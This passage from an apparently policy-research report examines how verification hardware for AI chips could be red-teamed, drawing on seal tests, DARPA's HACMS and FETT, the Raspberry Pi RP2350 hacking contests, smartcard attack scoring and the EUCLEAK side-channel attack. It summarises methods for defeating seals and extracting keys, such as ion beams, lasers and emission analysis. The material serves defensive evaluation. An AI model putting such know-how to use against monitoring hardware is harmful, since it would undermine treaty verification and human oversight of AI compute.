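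Cooling creates permanent openings in the box. Some AI chips give off as much as 1,200 watts each, and that heat has to get out. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside, with radio sensors to detect changes in the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the box could pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. Attackers should test these features as well as the lid. The IAEA warns in its handbook that inspectors must check the container and the wire as well as the seal, since someone could get in through the side and leave the seal intact.

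Heat can also cause false alarms. White and colleagues built a prototype seal that turns black when air gets in. Of 83 made for testing, five changed colour without tampering, one when it left the air-free workspace and four when someone threaded the wire. Others darkened noticeably within four days at 55°C, and even at room temperature some became dark enough after three or four months to look tampered with. An enclosure for AI chips should therefore spend months at its working temperature before anyone measures how well inspectors can read it.

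Attackers will need many copies of the enclosure to practise on. Johnston and Garcia wanted dozens or even hundreds of samples of each seal, but clients often gave them one and asked for it back undamaged. Filling a hundred enclosures with eight chips each would cost $24 million at $30,000 per chip. Most of the copies could hold heaters instead of chips, and the attackers could keep a few complete servers for the final attacks.

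Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that some older seals can apparently be broken, but expect that tampering with a large share of a data centre's chips would be difficult to hide. Their argument depends on the chance of discovery, because the work itself would not be much of an obstacle. At the Los Alamos medians, one practised person could defeat the seals on all 12,500 servers of a 100,000-chip site in about 150 hours, with about $1,100 of extra supplies. If inspectors check every seal and have an independent 1% chance of spotting each altered one, they have a 95% chance of catching a cheat who alters 300. But if the attack leaves nothing that the inspectors' procedure can detect, altering more seals does not increase the chance of being caught.

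## Contracted teams and public bounties on secure processors

A secure processor has to keep its keys secret and refuse unapproved software while someone is attacking it, whereas a seal only has to show that someone opened the box. Testing the processor therefore takes people who understand circuits and code. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, hired a professional red team for one programme in the 2010s and let hundreds of freelance researchers attack the products of another in 2020. In 2024 Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers, offered a cash prize to anyone who could read a secret stored in its new chip.

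### A hired team with the source code

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tried to build vehicle software without the bugs that hackers usually exploit, mainly by proving mathematically that the code met its specification. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) give the fullest account in *The HACMS program*. All three managed the programme at DARPA, so they had an interest in its success.

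The programme began with the red team attacking the unmodified vehicles. The team had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. It could take over a small quadcopter in flight and lock out its operator.

Engineers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software. Among other things, they proved that it would discard any message that was malformed or did not come from an authorised sender. They delivered the new version after 16 months. The red team got another six weeks, with all the code and design documents, but this time could not break in.

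By the next test, engineers had applied the same methods to an unmanned Boeing helicopter, and both it and the quadcopter ran their critical code beside ordinary, unverified software. Fisher and colleagues report that the red team began this harder test with full administrator control of the unverified part. After six weeks, the team still could not break out of that part or disrupt the flight, although it once wrecked the quadcopter's camera software while the aircraft was in the air.

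The red team had the same time and similar access before and after the redesign, so its later failure is more informative than it would be alone. A sponsor who had tested only the finished vehicles could not have told whether the attack failed because the software was secure or because the attackers lacked skill. The comparison is limited, though, because the original quadcopter had almost no security. Taking it over shows that the attackers were competent, but not that they could have broken into something moderately well defended.

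Giving attackers control of part of the system from the start is also a good idea for AI hardware. The prover already controls the server around a verification device, and a red team that has to spend a month gaining the same control has a month less to attack the device.

HACMS did not test physical attacks, and it assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Fisher and colleagues explain that a remote attack can hit many vehicles at once, whereas physical attacks on that scale take far more resources. Leaving out physical attacks makes sense for helicopters but not for a data centre whose owner may be the attacker. The results therefore support using verified software in a monitoring device but provide no evidence about the chip that runs it.

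The same limit appeared when the programming-language researcher John Regehr stress-tested CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof of correctness. The bugs he found were in a section the proof did not cover and in the proof's description of the hardware. In six years of processor time, he found no errors in the proven section of the kind he had found in every other compiler he tested.

The last phase of HACMS was closer to the problem of data-centre repairs. The team showed that a maintenance worker who loaded malware, or a camera that arrived already infected, could not make the helicopter leave its permitted area. However, the demonstration covered only two chosen threats, and a red team free to pick its own insider attack might have done better.

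### Ten flaws in 13,000 hours

DARPA's next trial used far more people. Its System Security Integration Through Hardware and Firmware programme (SSITH) was developing processors that block common kinds of software attack in hardware. To test the prototypes, DARPA ran a bounty called Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT) from July to October 2020. DARPA worked with Synack, a company that organises vetted freelance hackers, and also admitted newcomers who qualified through a Synack contest. DARPA's *FETT BUG BOUNTY* lists five designs from four teams: two from Lockheed Martin and one each from the University of Michigan, MIT, and a joint team from SRI International and the University of Cambridge.

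DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) reports that more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on the attacks and found ten valid vulnerabilities, seven rated Critical and three High. Most of the critical ones came from interactions between the hardware, its firmware and the operating system, so tests of each part alone could easily have missed them. DARPA also mentions more than 980 processors, which were presumably hosted copies of the five designs.

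The design teams fixed four of the flaws during the event and the researchers checked the repairs, though another DARPA summary lists only three. DARPA expected the teams to deal with the rest in the programme's final phase or outside the funded work. At least six serious flaws still had no verified repair when DARPA announced that the bounty had proved the processors could "thwart sophisticated attacks".

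The 580 people spent 13,000 hours in total, which is nearly seven years of full-time work for one person but an average of only about 22 hours each, or less than three working days. Most of them probably had barely enough time to learn how an experimental processor worked.

In Synack's *How I hacked my way to the top*, the bounty's leading researcher describes finding four flaws in MIT's design and two in the SRI and Cambridge design. These were apparently six of the ten found in the bounty, and they included the first successful attack on each design. Without this researcher, DARPA might have announced four flaws instead of ten, even though the processors would have been no stronger. The researcher qualified in June, started in August and found the last flaw in the final week, which suggests that a longer event would have found more.

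Both designs were open source, and the researcher prepared by reading a lot of code. Published code makes flaws easier to find, so the number of flaws found may depend more on whether outsiders could study a design than on how weak it was.

The hardware seems to have done fairly well against the attacks it was designed to stop, and the better evidence for this is the kind of flaws people found. DARPA had loaded the test systems with vulnerable programs that an attacker could exploit on an unprotected processor, but most of the valid reports came from a harder challenge, in which researchers wrote their own vulnerable programs to get around the protections.

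The researchers connected through Amazon's cloud to reprogrammable chips that imitated the new processors, whose final silicon did not exist yet. Despite the word "tampering" in the bounty's name, they could not physically tamper with the hardware. That was reasonable for SSITH, which addressed attacks through software. For AI verification, a remote trial could test firmware, attestation software and the rules that a guarantee processor applies, but not the processor's resistance to probes and lasers.

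Remote trials are also easy to repeat. DARPA released the testing platform as open source in June 2021 (DARPA, 2021), so a sponsor could put a repaired design back online for a new group of attackers without shipping any hardware.

### A prize for one secret

Raspberry Pi's RP2350 is a microcontroller, a small processor for controlling devices, that costs about a dollar. It has secure boot, write-once memory for keys, and detectors for some kinds of physical interference. Longview wanted researchers to attack similar features on AI chips. Raspberry Pi had two well-known hardware-security specialists test the chip before its release. Then, in August 2024, Raspberry Pi's *Can you hack our new chip?* announced a $10,000 prize for the first person to extract a secret from the locked memory within 30 days.

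In September, Raspberry Pi's Chris Boross wrote that "no one has managed to break the security on our new chip yet", as quoted by Halfacree in *Raspberry Pi Doubles the RP2350 Security Bug Bounty Prize to $20,000*. The company doubled the prize and extended the contest to the end of December, for a total of nearly five months.

The contest had four valid entries by the new deadline. The rules promised only one prize, but Raspberry Pi paid each winner the full $20,000, or $80,000 in total, according to its *Security through transparency*. Hextree, a security firm the company had hired to evaluate the chip, found a fifth weakness outside the contest.

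So the chip had at least five exploitable weaknesses during the month when nobody won the contest. The most likely reason is that a month was too short. Marius Muench, one of the eventual winners, called the work a "multi-month project" with many dead ends. The larger prize may also have helped, but the company raised the prize and extended the deadline together, so nobody can separate their effects.

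All five attacks required physical access to the chip. The *USENIX WOOT’25 Artifact Appendix* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) lists the equipment for each. Two used tools that disturb the chip's supply voltage, one used electromagnetic pulses, one used a laser, and one used a focused ion beam, an instrument that chip makers use to examine faulty circuits.

The ion beam is by far the most expensive. The security company IOActive, whose team was one of the four winners, estimates in *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) that one costs several hundred thousand dollars, plus tens of thousands a year to run, though attackers can rent time on one at a university. IOActive also estimates that a skilled attacker would need one or two weeks to prepare on blank chips and then a day or two for each target. The winner who used a laser built his own system on a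 limited budget. Raspberry Pi later lowered its estimates of what laser attacks cost and how well its detectors worked.

The RP2350 stores its keys in a standard memory block from Synopsys, and IOActive thinks the ion-beam attack is highly likely to work on every product that uses the same family of blocks made by the same manufacturing process. IOActive had not tested other suppliers' memory. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, quote an earlier claim that the contents of such memory were "virtually impossible to detect" by physical attack. They also knew of a prominent security-testing firm whose policy was to treat this type of memory as safe.

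This is a good argument for prizes. The company offered $20,000 for attacks on a one-dollar chip and learned that a common assumption about key storage was wrong. Anyone planning to keep attestation keys in similar memory would want to know that before choosing a supplier.

### What the rules counted as a win

IOActive's ion-beam entry might not have won under a strict reading of the rules. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge at DEF CON 2024* (2024) asked contestants to make the chip run unauthorised code and use that access to read the secret. IOActive read the memory without running any code on the chip, and recovered a combination of neighbouring bits, not the complete secret. The judges accepted the entry anyway. A sponsor who wanted a favourable result could have rejected it for either reason and announced three winners, leaving out the most widely applicable finding.

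Raspberry Pi did have a safeguard against this. One of the three judges was independent, and that judge had the deciding vote in any disagreement.

The rules were also too generous for a treaty test because they let contestants ruin the chip. Muench and colleagues warn that some of the necessary modifications are irreversible and potentially destructive. A smuggler who wants to fake an AI chip's location needs its secret key but also needs the chip to keep working. Destroying one chip to read its key may gain the smuggler nothing if every chip has its own key, but it could expose thousands of chips if they share one. A contest for verification hardware should therefore specify what condition the device must be in afterwards and whether an inspector will examine it.

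The rules also excluded Raspberry Pi's own staff and contractors, residents of Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea and several other places, and anyone subject to export controls or sanctions. These exclusions probably made little difference for a commercial chip. But a contest meant to reassure both the United States and China would need strong entrants from both countries, and export controls could make it difficult to lend leading AI chips to Chinese entrants.

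### Repairs and a second contest

Raspberry Pi released a corrected version of the chip, called A4, at the end of July 2025. The company's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* says that A4 fixed four of the five weaknesses. For the fifth, in the memory block, the company promised advice on storing secrets so that they are harder to read. It stopped making the original version and withdrew unsold stock, but it planned to use about 30,000 chips of an intermediate version, with only some of the fixes, in its own boards.

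This response was quick and unusually open, but the corrected chip arrived almost a year after the original went on sale. By then the company had sold more than half a million boards containing an RP2350. Owners of the older chips could turn off some vulnerable features but could not install the new circuitry.

Raspberry Pi launched a second $20,000 contest, narrower than the first, along with the A4. Entrants had to find a practical way to recover an encryption key by measuring the chip's power use or other emissions while it decrypted software. Nobody had succeeded after three months, and the company extended the deadline to the end of December (*RP2350 hacking challenge 2*, 2025). There was still no winner after almost six months.

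Raspberry Pi then made the task easier, according to its *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*. It switched off one of the main defences, which shuffles the order of operations, and moved the deadline to 30 April 2026 and later to 31 October. The company's own analysts could tell two extreme keys apart but could not turn this into a useful attack. Raspberry Pi had apparently not announced a winner by early December 2026. One reader commented that the bounty was "way too low to attract those with the skills and the will".

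Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of a company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, broke the A4 while that contest was still open. The laboratory set up an A4 chip according to the rules of the first contest and recovered a secret from its memory, using about $250,000 of equipment. It published the attack on 18 September 2026 in *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug*.

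The attack did not go through the encryption software, so it could not have won the second contest. Both results can be right, because the encryption may be strong even though an attacker can extract the chip's secrets another way. An official who read only that the contest had run for over a year without a winner would have badly overestimated the chip's security.

Raspberry Pi also had not offered the original prize again for the repaired chip. The repairs got a serious test only because an outside laboratory chose to run one. For a readiness gate, the sponsor would have to budget for a test of the repairs from the start.

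### Prize money and effort

Neither DARPA nor Raspberry Pi published both what it paid and how long the attackers worked, so a full comparison is impossible. The table counts a month of one expert's time as 160 hours.

| Trial | Effort | Money | Money per expert-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS | Six weeks a round, team size not given | Contract price not given | Unknown |
| FETT | About 81 expert-months | Total bounties not given | About $1,200 for each $100,000 paid |
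| RP2350, first contest | "Multi-month" for one winner | $20,000 to each of four winners | $6,700 to $10,000, if a winner worked alone for two or three months full-time |
| RP2350, second contest | Not given | $20,000, apparently unclaimed | Nothing so far |

The figure for the first RP2350 contest overstates how well the prize pays, because it counts only winners and ignores what they spent on equipment. Contestants must decide whether to enter before they know whether they will win. Suppose an expert needs three months and has a one-in-four chance of winning. A $20,000 prize is then worth $5,000 on average, or about $1,700 per month of work.

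If security specialists with these skills cost an employer an illustrative $25,000 a month, the prize would have to be $300,000 to match that at the same odds. That is 15 times what Raspberry Pi offered, and it would still not cover a laser or an ion beam. The low prize may explain why the second contest was quiet, but not why the first, with the same prize, eventually had four winners.

The first contest turned out as it did partly because people took part for reasons other than money, and the prize served mostly to invite them. Zonenberg and colleagues were already looking for a chip on which to try an idea about this kind of memory. They chose the RP2350 because it was cheap, required no confidentiality agreement, and had a maker whose bounty suggested that it would cooperate and publish the result. Their employer, IOActive, wanted a project that would demonstrate its skill at invasive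 attacks.

A treaty sponsor might lose these volunteers. Their criteria ruled out many smartcard chips because of confidentiality agreements, and an attack on verification hardware could be far more sensitive. Raspberry Pi's Eben Upton acknowledged in a reply to a reader that the best balance between secrecy and openness may change as more vulnerable devices come into use. If contestants cannot publish, the sponsor will have to pay them closer to the full cost of their time.

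A state could employ 50 specialists for two years instead of depending on volunteers. That would give it 1,200 expert-months, about 15 times the effort in FETT. At $25,000 per expert-month, the team would cost $30 million, which is a lot for a security test but only 1% of the price of 100,000 AI chips at $30,000 each. Raspberry Pi's four prizes combined would pay the team for less than a day and a half, and Ledger's equipment would cost less than 1% of the team's budget.

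The sponsor of a contest does not have to match this spending, because it only needs to attract one person with the right idea. In FETT, one researcher found most of the flaws. But when nobody wins, such a large gap in spending makes it hard to conclude that a state would fail too.

### Making a quiet contest more informative

A contest may end without a winner because the hardware is strong, but also because the prize was too small, the rules excluded the best attack, or the right experts never heard about it or had better things to do. The sponsor can check some of these explanations, but only if it plans for them.

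The simplest step is to record effort. Synack's arrangement let DARPA report hours as well as findings, while Raspberry Pi announced the winners of its first contest without saying how many people had tried. Total hours are not enough, because 13,000 hours could mean many people working for three days each or a few working for a year. A sponsor should also ask what equipment participants used and what they tried before giving up. Few people will write a careful report about a failure for free, so the sponsor may have to pay for those reports. Raspberry Pi invited people with partial results to get in touch, but offered money only for a successful attack.

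Sponsors can also include a target that they know is breakable, as HACMS did with its unimproved vehicles. A contest for an AI chip enclosure could hand out some units with a planted weakness about as hard to find as the ones the designers worry about. If nobody reports it, the contest has not reached the right people, and the lack of reports about the other units is little evidence that they are secure. Planting several weaknesses of increasing difficulty, like the graded fakes in Field Test 34, would show roughly how good the attackers were.

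Raspberry Pi's decision to remove a defence partway through its second contest suggests another approach, in which a sponsor keeps weakening the device until somebody wins. If a team broke an enclosure with one of its three sensors switched off, but failed for another six months with all three on, that would be some evidence that the third sensor matters, since the team had already shown that it was capable. Apparently nobody has beaten even the weakened version in the RP2350 contest, so it remains unclear whether the encryption is very good or the people who could break it are working on something else.

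## Smartcard certification and the pricing of attacks

Bank cards, passports and SIM cards contain chips that have to keep a key secret from whoever is holding them. Before a maker can sell such a chip for the most sensitive uses, a licensed laboratory usually has to attack it. The laboratory scores each attack that works by the time, skill and equipment it needs, and the chip passes if no score is below the pass mark. None of the proposals for AI chips has a readiness gate with a numerical pass mark like this one.

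### Who licenses and pays the laboratories

Smartcard laboratories follow the Common Criteria, the standard the IAEA drew on for its draft scheme. The sponsor, usually the product's maker, applies for a certificate. A laboratory evaluates the product. A certification body, often a government agency, supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate.

A report from BSI (2025), Germany's federal office for information security, describes how one family of smartcard chips was certified. The German chip maker Infineon developed the chips and sponsored the certification. TÜV Informationstechnik, a laboratory that BSI recognises, evaluated the chips. BSI monitored the evaluation to keep its standards the same across laboratories, and signed the certificate.

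Under EUCC, the European Union's newer certification scheme, a laboratory also needs accreditation to show that it is technically competent. The national accreditors have not settled how to judge that competence. Their association, European Accreditation, arranged a workshop for April 2026 because two years of experience had revealed several issues, especially with the laboratories.

The sponsor normally chooses the laboratory and pays it. A laboratory that fails many products may therefore lose customers, although one that passes weak products risks its licence. The maker can challenge the scores before certification, and if the two sides cannot agree, the certification body decides. Challenges can correct mistakes, but they probably mostly raise scores, since a maker has little reason to complain that an attack on its product was rated too difficult.

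### What the evaluators get

The Common Criteria have five levels of vulnerability analysis. At the highest, AVA_VAN.5, the laboratory sees the source code and circuit designs. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, gives the detailed rules for this work in the EU. Evaluators usually have to visit the maker's premises to see the most closely guarded design data.

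ENISA expects the attack testing of a new chip to take about three person-months, after a separate analysis on paper. It expects testing to take one to three person-months for a product built on an already certified chip. A state with 50 specialists working for two years would have about 400 times as much labour as the laboratory has for a new chip.

The guidance does not fix how many samples the laboratory receives, but it allows special samples that save time. An "open sample" lets evaluators run their own test programs or switch off certain protections. They can use it to find a weak spot quickly and then attack the normal chip there. On a "sample with known secrets", they already know the key, so they can tell whether a partial result is correct without recovering the rest. The laboratory must explain which attack it plans before it asks for either kind.

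Evaluators may also stop early and estimate how long a complete attack would take. If the maker disputes a well-supported estimate, the laboratory has to run extra tests, which do not reduce the time available for other attacks.

The guidance describes families of attack that every laboratory must consider, such as probing the circuit, disturbing it with light or voltage, and measuring its power use. Evaluators do not have to try all of these, and ENISA encourages them to look for new ones. Certification bodies hold the detailed attack catalogues, which Eurosmart (2026), the smartcard industry's trade association, says are highly sensitive and must remain protected. American and Chinese evaluators working on a treaty would need a similar catalogue, and each side would have to reveal some of its best methods or settle for a weaker shared list.

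### How the scoring works

The score has two parts. The first covers finding the attack, demonstrating it and writing step-by-step instructions. The second covers repeating the attack on another copy of the chip, which ENISA assumes a different attacker does using those instructions. The general Common Criteria method does not separate the two. Smartcard users wanted the distinction because an attack becomes much more dangerous once somebody publishes a script for it.

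The table shows the points for each factor, with finding before the slash and repeating after it.

| Factor | Points for finding / repeating |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; known to only a few individuals 9/not practical |
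| Access to samples | Under 10 chips 0/0; under 30 1/2; under 100 2/4; over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several bespoke types 7/8 |
| Open samples or known secrets | Public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (finding only) |

A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust the settings, while an expert can adapt a procedure or invent one. Equipment counts as standard up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000 and bespoke above that, though evaluators also consider whether an attacker could rent it. They can award the points for an attack that takes more than four months only if measurements support that estimate.

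An attack's score is the sum of the points for finding it and for repeating it. A total of 0 to 15 earns no rating, 16 to 20 is Basic, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High. To pass at AVA_VAN.5, a chip must have no known attack that scores below 31. If any factor is "not practical", the attack counts as High regardless of the other points.

### A worked example

Suppose a monitoring device for AI chips keeps its attestation key in a security chip, and a laboratory finds a way to extract the key. The design is public, as it might be under a treaty. How the laboratory extracts the key does not matter for the score.

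| Factor | What the attack needs | Finding | Repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Six weeks to find, two weeks to repeat | 5 | 6 |
| Expertise | An expert each time | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge | Public documents | 0 | 0 |
| Samples | 20 to find, one to repeat | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment | One machine costing €250,000 | 5 | 6 |
| Open samples | None | 0 | – |
| Total | | 16 | 16 |

The total is 32, so the device passes at the highest level even though the laboratory knows how to break it. The certificate would mean only that the attack takes substantial resources.

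Small changes in the machine's price or the attack's speed reverse the result. If the price falls to €190,000, the machine counts as specialised equipment. The attack then loses two points in each phase and scores 28, so the device fails although nothing about it has changed. If the machine stays expensive but a better script cuts the repeat time from two weeks to five days, the attack scores 30 and the device fails by one point.

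A shared key has a much larger effect. If an attack reveals a master key common to every chip, ENISA generally gives no points for repeating it, because the instructions would include the key. The example would then score 16, which is only Basic. A maker could gain more by giving each device its own key than by making the chip much harder to open.

The top band is still demanding by commercial standards. The ion-beam attack on Raspberry Pi's RP2350 scores roughly 27 points, using IOActive's time estimates and assuming an expert attacker, bespoke equipment, public information and fewer than ten samples. Allowing more than a month for the original research raises the score to 29. A chip could therefore fail at this level even if the attack requires equipment as expensive as an ion beam.

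### Fixed tests under FIPS 140-3

For cryptographic hardware, the United States and Canada instead use FIPS 140-3, a standard with a fixed list of requirements for each of four security levels. An accredited laboratory checks the product against the list. At Level 2, the product must show evidence of tampering. At Level 3, it must also erase its unprotected keys if someone opens a cover or door. Level 4 requires a protective envelope that detects penetration from any direction, along with protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages.

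Rivals can agree on fixed tests more easily than on attack scores. When an inspector opens an enclosure's door, the enclosure either erases its keys or doesn't, and a second laboratory can repeat the test. With attack scores, two laboratories might disagree about whether the attacker in the worked example has to be an expert or only proficient, and their totals would then differ by five points, enough to change the result.

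The disadvantage of checklist testing is that attackers can read the list too. Eurosmart (2019) objected to checklist testing in general because an attacker who knows which tests a product has passed can skip those methods and concentrate on the parts the tests left out. It considered checklists suitable only for the lower assurance levels. Eurosmart's members have invested heavily in Common Criteria certification, so it is not neutral, but its objection is sound.

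For AI hardware, the two approaches would work well in sequence. Fixed tests could reject an enclosure that fails to detect drilling, at little cost and before experts spend months on it. An enclosure that passes would still need expert testing to justify relying on it.

### A flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

In September 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published an attack on Infineon's security chips. The best-known affected product was the YubiKey 5, a small device for signing in to online accounts. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) reports that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis.

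When one of these chips signed a message, the time one calculation took depended slightly on a secret number. An attacker who measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions could use this variation to work out the signing key and clone the device. Roche needed only a few minutes with the chip, and then about a day of computing. The measuring equipment cost about €10,000, plus €30,000 for an oscilloscope, though he thought a cheaper one would have worked.

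Finding the attack was much harder. The project took two years and at one point seemed to be over. Roche could not choose or see the YubiKey's keys, so he first studied a programmable smartcard with a similar chip. The card served much the same purpose as a laboratory's sample with known secrets, but anyone could buy one.

Even on a generous count, this attack scores about 28 points. Finding it scores six points for a long search, five for an expert, three for specialised equipment and two for realising that the other card could serve as a substitute. Repeating it adds at most four points each for time, expertise and equipment. This is not an official rating, but it suggests that the scoring system was strict enough to fail the chips at AVA_VAN.5, and that they passed because the evaluators had not found the flaw.

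The evaluators also had an advantage over Roche, because laboratories at this level can read Infineon's code, while he had to infer it from the chip's emissions. Timing leaks were a familiar weakness, though Roche knew of no earlier attack of this type on this algorithm. Infineon had added a countermeasure that disguised the secret number. Evaluators may have noticed the timing variation and decided that the countermeasure made it harmless.

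The 80 evaluations provided less assurance than their number suggests. If each had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, there would have been about a 98% chance that at least one found it. But many of them covered successive versions of the same products, and laboratories reuse earlier results. BSI's 2025 report, for example, describes a recertification that reused results from the previous year's evaluation. A treaty body that wants a second opinion should therefore ask for a new attack by people who have not relied on the first team's analysis.

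Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, also sold a version for customers who required FIPS validation. That version contained the same type of Infineon chip, so the fixed tests used for FIPS had not exposed the problem either.

### What happened to the certificates

Roche told Infineon, Yubico and the German and French authorities about the attack in April 2024. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's code with its own and released the new version in May. Infineon confirmed in July that it had a working fix.

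The repaired products then needed new certificates. *EUCLEAK*, a report by the German technology news site heise online, describes three that BSI issued for Infineon's Trusted Platform Modules, which protect cryptographic keys. BSI's list of certified products, *Zertifizierte Produkte*, dates two of them to 9 and 14 October 2024, about 11 weeks after Infineon confirmed the repair. Until then, buyers could not get a version of those modules that was both repaired and certified.

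BSI told heise online that it was still analysing other products. Some could receive updates, while users of others might have to manage the risk. Many YubiKeys were in the second group because their owners cannot update the firmware. Yubico said it would consider replacements case by case, but early reports in heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* indicated that it was refusing requests from individuals.

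The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) treats a change that repairs an exploitable flaw as major, which should require a new evaluation. If an unchanged product fails a reassessment because attackers have improved, the certification body should withdraw its certificate, though it may issue another with a different scope. These rules are close to what a readiness gate requires after a failure.

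Withdrawing a certificate does not take the device out of use, however. Eurosmart (2022) notes that governments can hardly replace identity documents whose chips have become less secure, partly because so many have been issued. Replacing millions of monitoring devices under a treaty would pose the same difficulty.

### What AI verification could borrow

The smartcard system's most useful feature for AI verification is that it scores finding an attack separately from repeating it. A state has to find an attack only once, but may have to repeat it on thousands of devices. However, the smartcard rules add the two scores, which is a poor fit when the attacker is a state.

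Suppose experts in several fields need six months, 200 chips and two kinds of bespoke equipment to find an attack. If the design is public, finding the attack scores 23. A proficient technician can then repeat it in under a week with standard equipment and one chip, so repeating it scores 8. The total is 31, and the device passes. Yet 250 technicians could alter one device in each of the 12,500 servers at a 100,000-chip site in about a year. An evaluator of AI hardware should report the two scores separately, so that a high score for finding an attack cannot offset a low score for repeating it.

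The scale also stops too early. All scores from 31 points upward fall into the same band, and a two-year search adds no more points than a five-month one. The highest rating means that a device resists attackers with considerable resources, but it does not establish that a state's full effort would fail.

Some "not practical" limits would be wrong for a state. For a product made in large numbers, ENISA treats an attack as impractical to find if it needs at least 2,000 samples, and as impractical to repeat if it needs at least 500. Those limits are sensible for a criminal who has to acquire bank cards. A prover with 100,000 AI chips already has 50 times as many as the higher limit, yet an attack that needed 2,000 would automatically count as High.

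Smartcard ratings also include points for secrecy that a treaty device may not have. A smartcard can gain up to nine points because only a few people know a design detail, and up to nine more because the maker guards its open samples. If both states helped to develop the device, neither can assume that the other doesn't know the design. Evaluators should score those factors as zero and check whether the device still passes.

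The table does not measure whether an inspector would notice the attack. Detection matters little when the target is a stolen bank card, but a covert adversary has to put the device back in apparently good condition. Roche opened two new YubiKeys, one in a few minutes and one in seconds, and left obvious damage to their plastic cases. He did not study how to repackage them. A treaty evaluator would have to study this, using blind inspections like those the Los Alamos team wanted for seals.

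A smartcard evaluation also covers less than an AI enclosure would need. CEN-CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, warned makers that a certificate may apply to only part of the finished product. For example, a certificate for a guarantee processor would not cover the cooling openings around it or the technician who repairs the server. The EU scheme has a separate category for "hardware devices with security boxes", such as payment terminals, with its own scoring guidance. That category is probably a better starting point for a sealed server.

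Tying certification to exact versions would be a constant problem. BSI's 2025 certificate covers 14 chip identifiers with specified firmware and software libraries, and it applies only if users follow the maker's security instructions. It lasts five years, but BSI recommends annual reassessment where users need current results. AI hardware and its firmware may change much faster than that. Designers could limit retesting by keeping the protected part small and stable, so that ordinary updates elsewhere do not require testers to attack it again.

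A treaty could not simply adopt the existing certificates. The participating European governments accept one another's smartcard results at the highest levels, but under the wider international arrangement, which includes the United States but not China, recognition generally stops at the second of seven assurance levels. A certificate for another Infineon chip carries the same limit (BSI, 2026). Even friendly governments do not automatically accept each other's most demanding hardware evaluations, so the United States and China would probably need to run theirs jointly or each repeat the attacks.

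## Who should attack, with what budget and access

Whether rival states test verification hardware together or separately, somebody has to choose the attackers, pay them and decide what access to give them. The table compares eight earlier cases with the trial that Lucid Computing has announced.

| Case | Attackers | Who paid | Money or effort | Duration | Design access | Physical samples | Publication |
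|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field Test 34 | Plant staff told to cheat | US government | About 43 person-years, including planning and analysis | Four months | Complete | 40 real weapons, 32 fakes | Classified, later released |
| Los Alamos seal tests | The laboratory's own team | Various sponsors | Median of $5 in tools per attack | Median of 12 minutes to devise an attack | Not given | Often one per client | Totals only |
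| IAEA equipment reviews | Independent reviewers | National support programmes | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | No results by device |
| HACMS | Hired professional team | DARPA | Not given | Six weeks a round | Source code and documents | The vehicles | Summary by the programme's managers |
| FETT | More than 580 freelancers | DARPA | 13,000 hours | About three months | At least two designs open source | None, remote access only | Number and severity of flaws |
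| RP2350, first contest | Eligible members of the public | Raspberry Pi | $80,000 in prizes | Nearly five months | Public documents | Chips at about $1 each | Methods published |
| Smartcard evaluation, new chip | Licensed laboratory | Usually the maker | About three person-months of attacks | Not given | Source code and circuit designs | Normal and special samples | Certificate and report, attack catalogue secret |
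| EUCLEAK | One researcher at NinjaLab | Not given | About €40,000 of equipment | Two years | None | Products on sale | Method published |
| Lucid Computing's testbed | Team under the host institute | Not given | Not given | 18 months | Not given | 16 AI chips in use | Promised for any result |

All the money figures leave out some costs. Attackers with full designs usually had little time, while Thomas Roche of NinjaLab had two years but no designs. As far as the published figures show, no device in the table has faced attackers with full designs, plenty of spare units and years to work, though a state could have all three.

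### Five possible attackers

The builder's contractors can start before a complete prototype exists and can ask the engineers which parts worry them. No other attacker will find ordinary mistakes as early or as cheaply. But the builder chooses what the contractors test and whether to hire them again, so they have a reason to be gentle. Good contractors also miss things. Raspberry Pi hired two well-known specialists before it released the RP2350, and the chip still went on sale with at least five exploitable weaknesses. Contractors are worth paying for during development, but their failure to break a device shouldn't count towards declaring it ready.

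Commercial laboratories already own the lasers and probes, and they have a common method for rating attacks. The hardware's makers usually hire them, which creates a conflict of interest, but a treaty body could remove it by hiring them directly. The best argument against relying on these laboratories is that about 80 evaluations missed the flaw Roche found in Infineon's chips. Laboratories that work from the same attack catalogue may share blind spots too. A government might also order a laboratory in its country to keep a finding quiet.

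An open contest can attract someone whose method nobody on the organising committee has thought of. In FETT one freelancer found most of the flaws, and the RP2350 contest exposed a weakness in a type of memory that a prominent testing firm treated as safe. But if nobody wins, the organisers learn little about the hardware. A treaty adds the risk that a contestant sells the finding elsewhere, since a way past a monitor that two governments rely on could be worth far more to either of them than a $20,000 prize.

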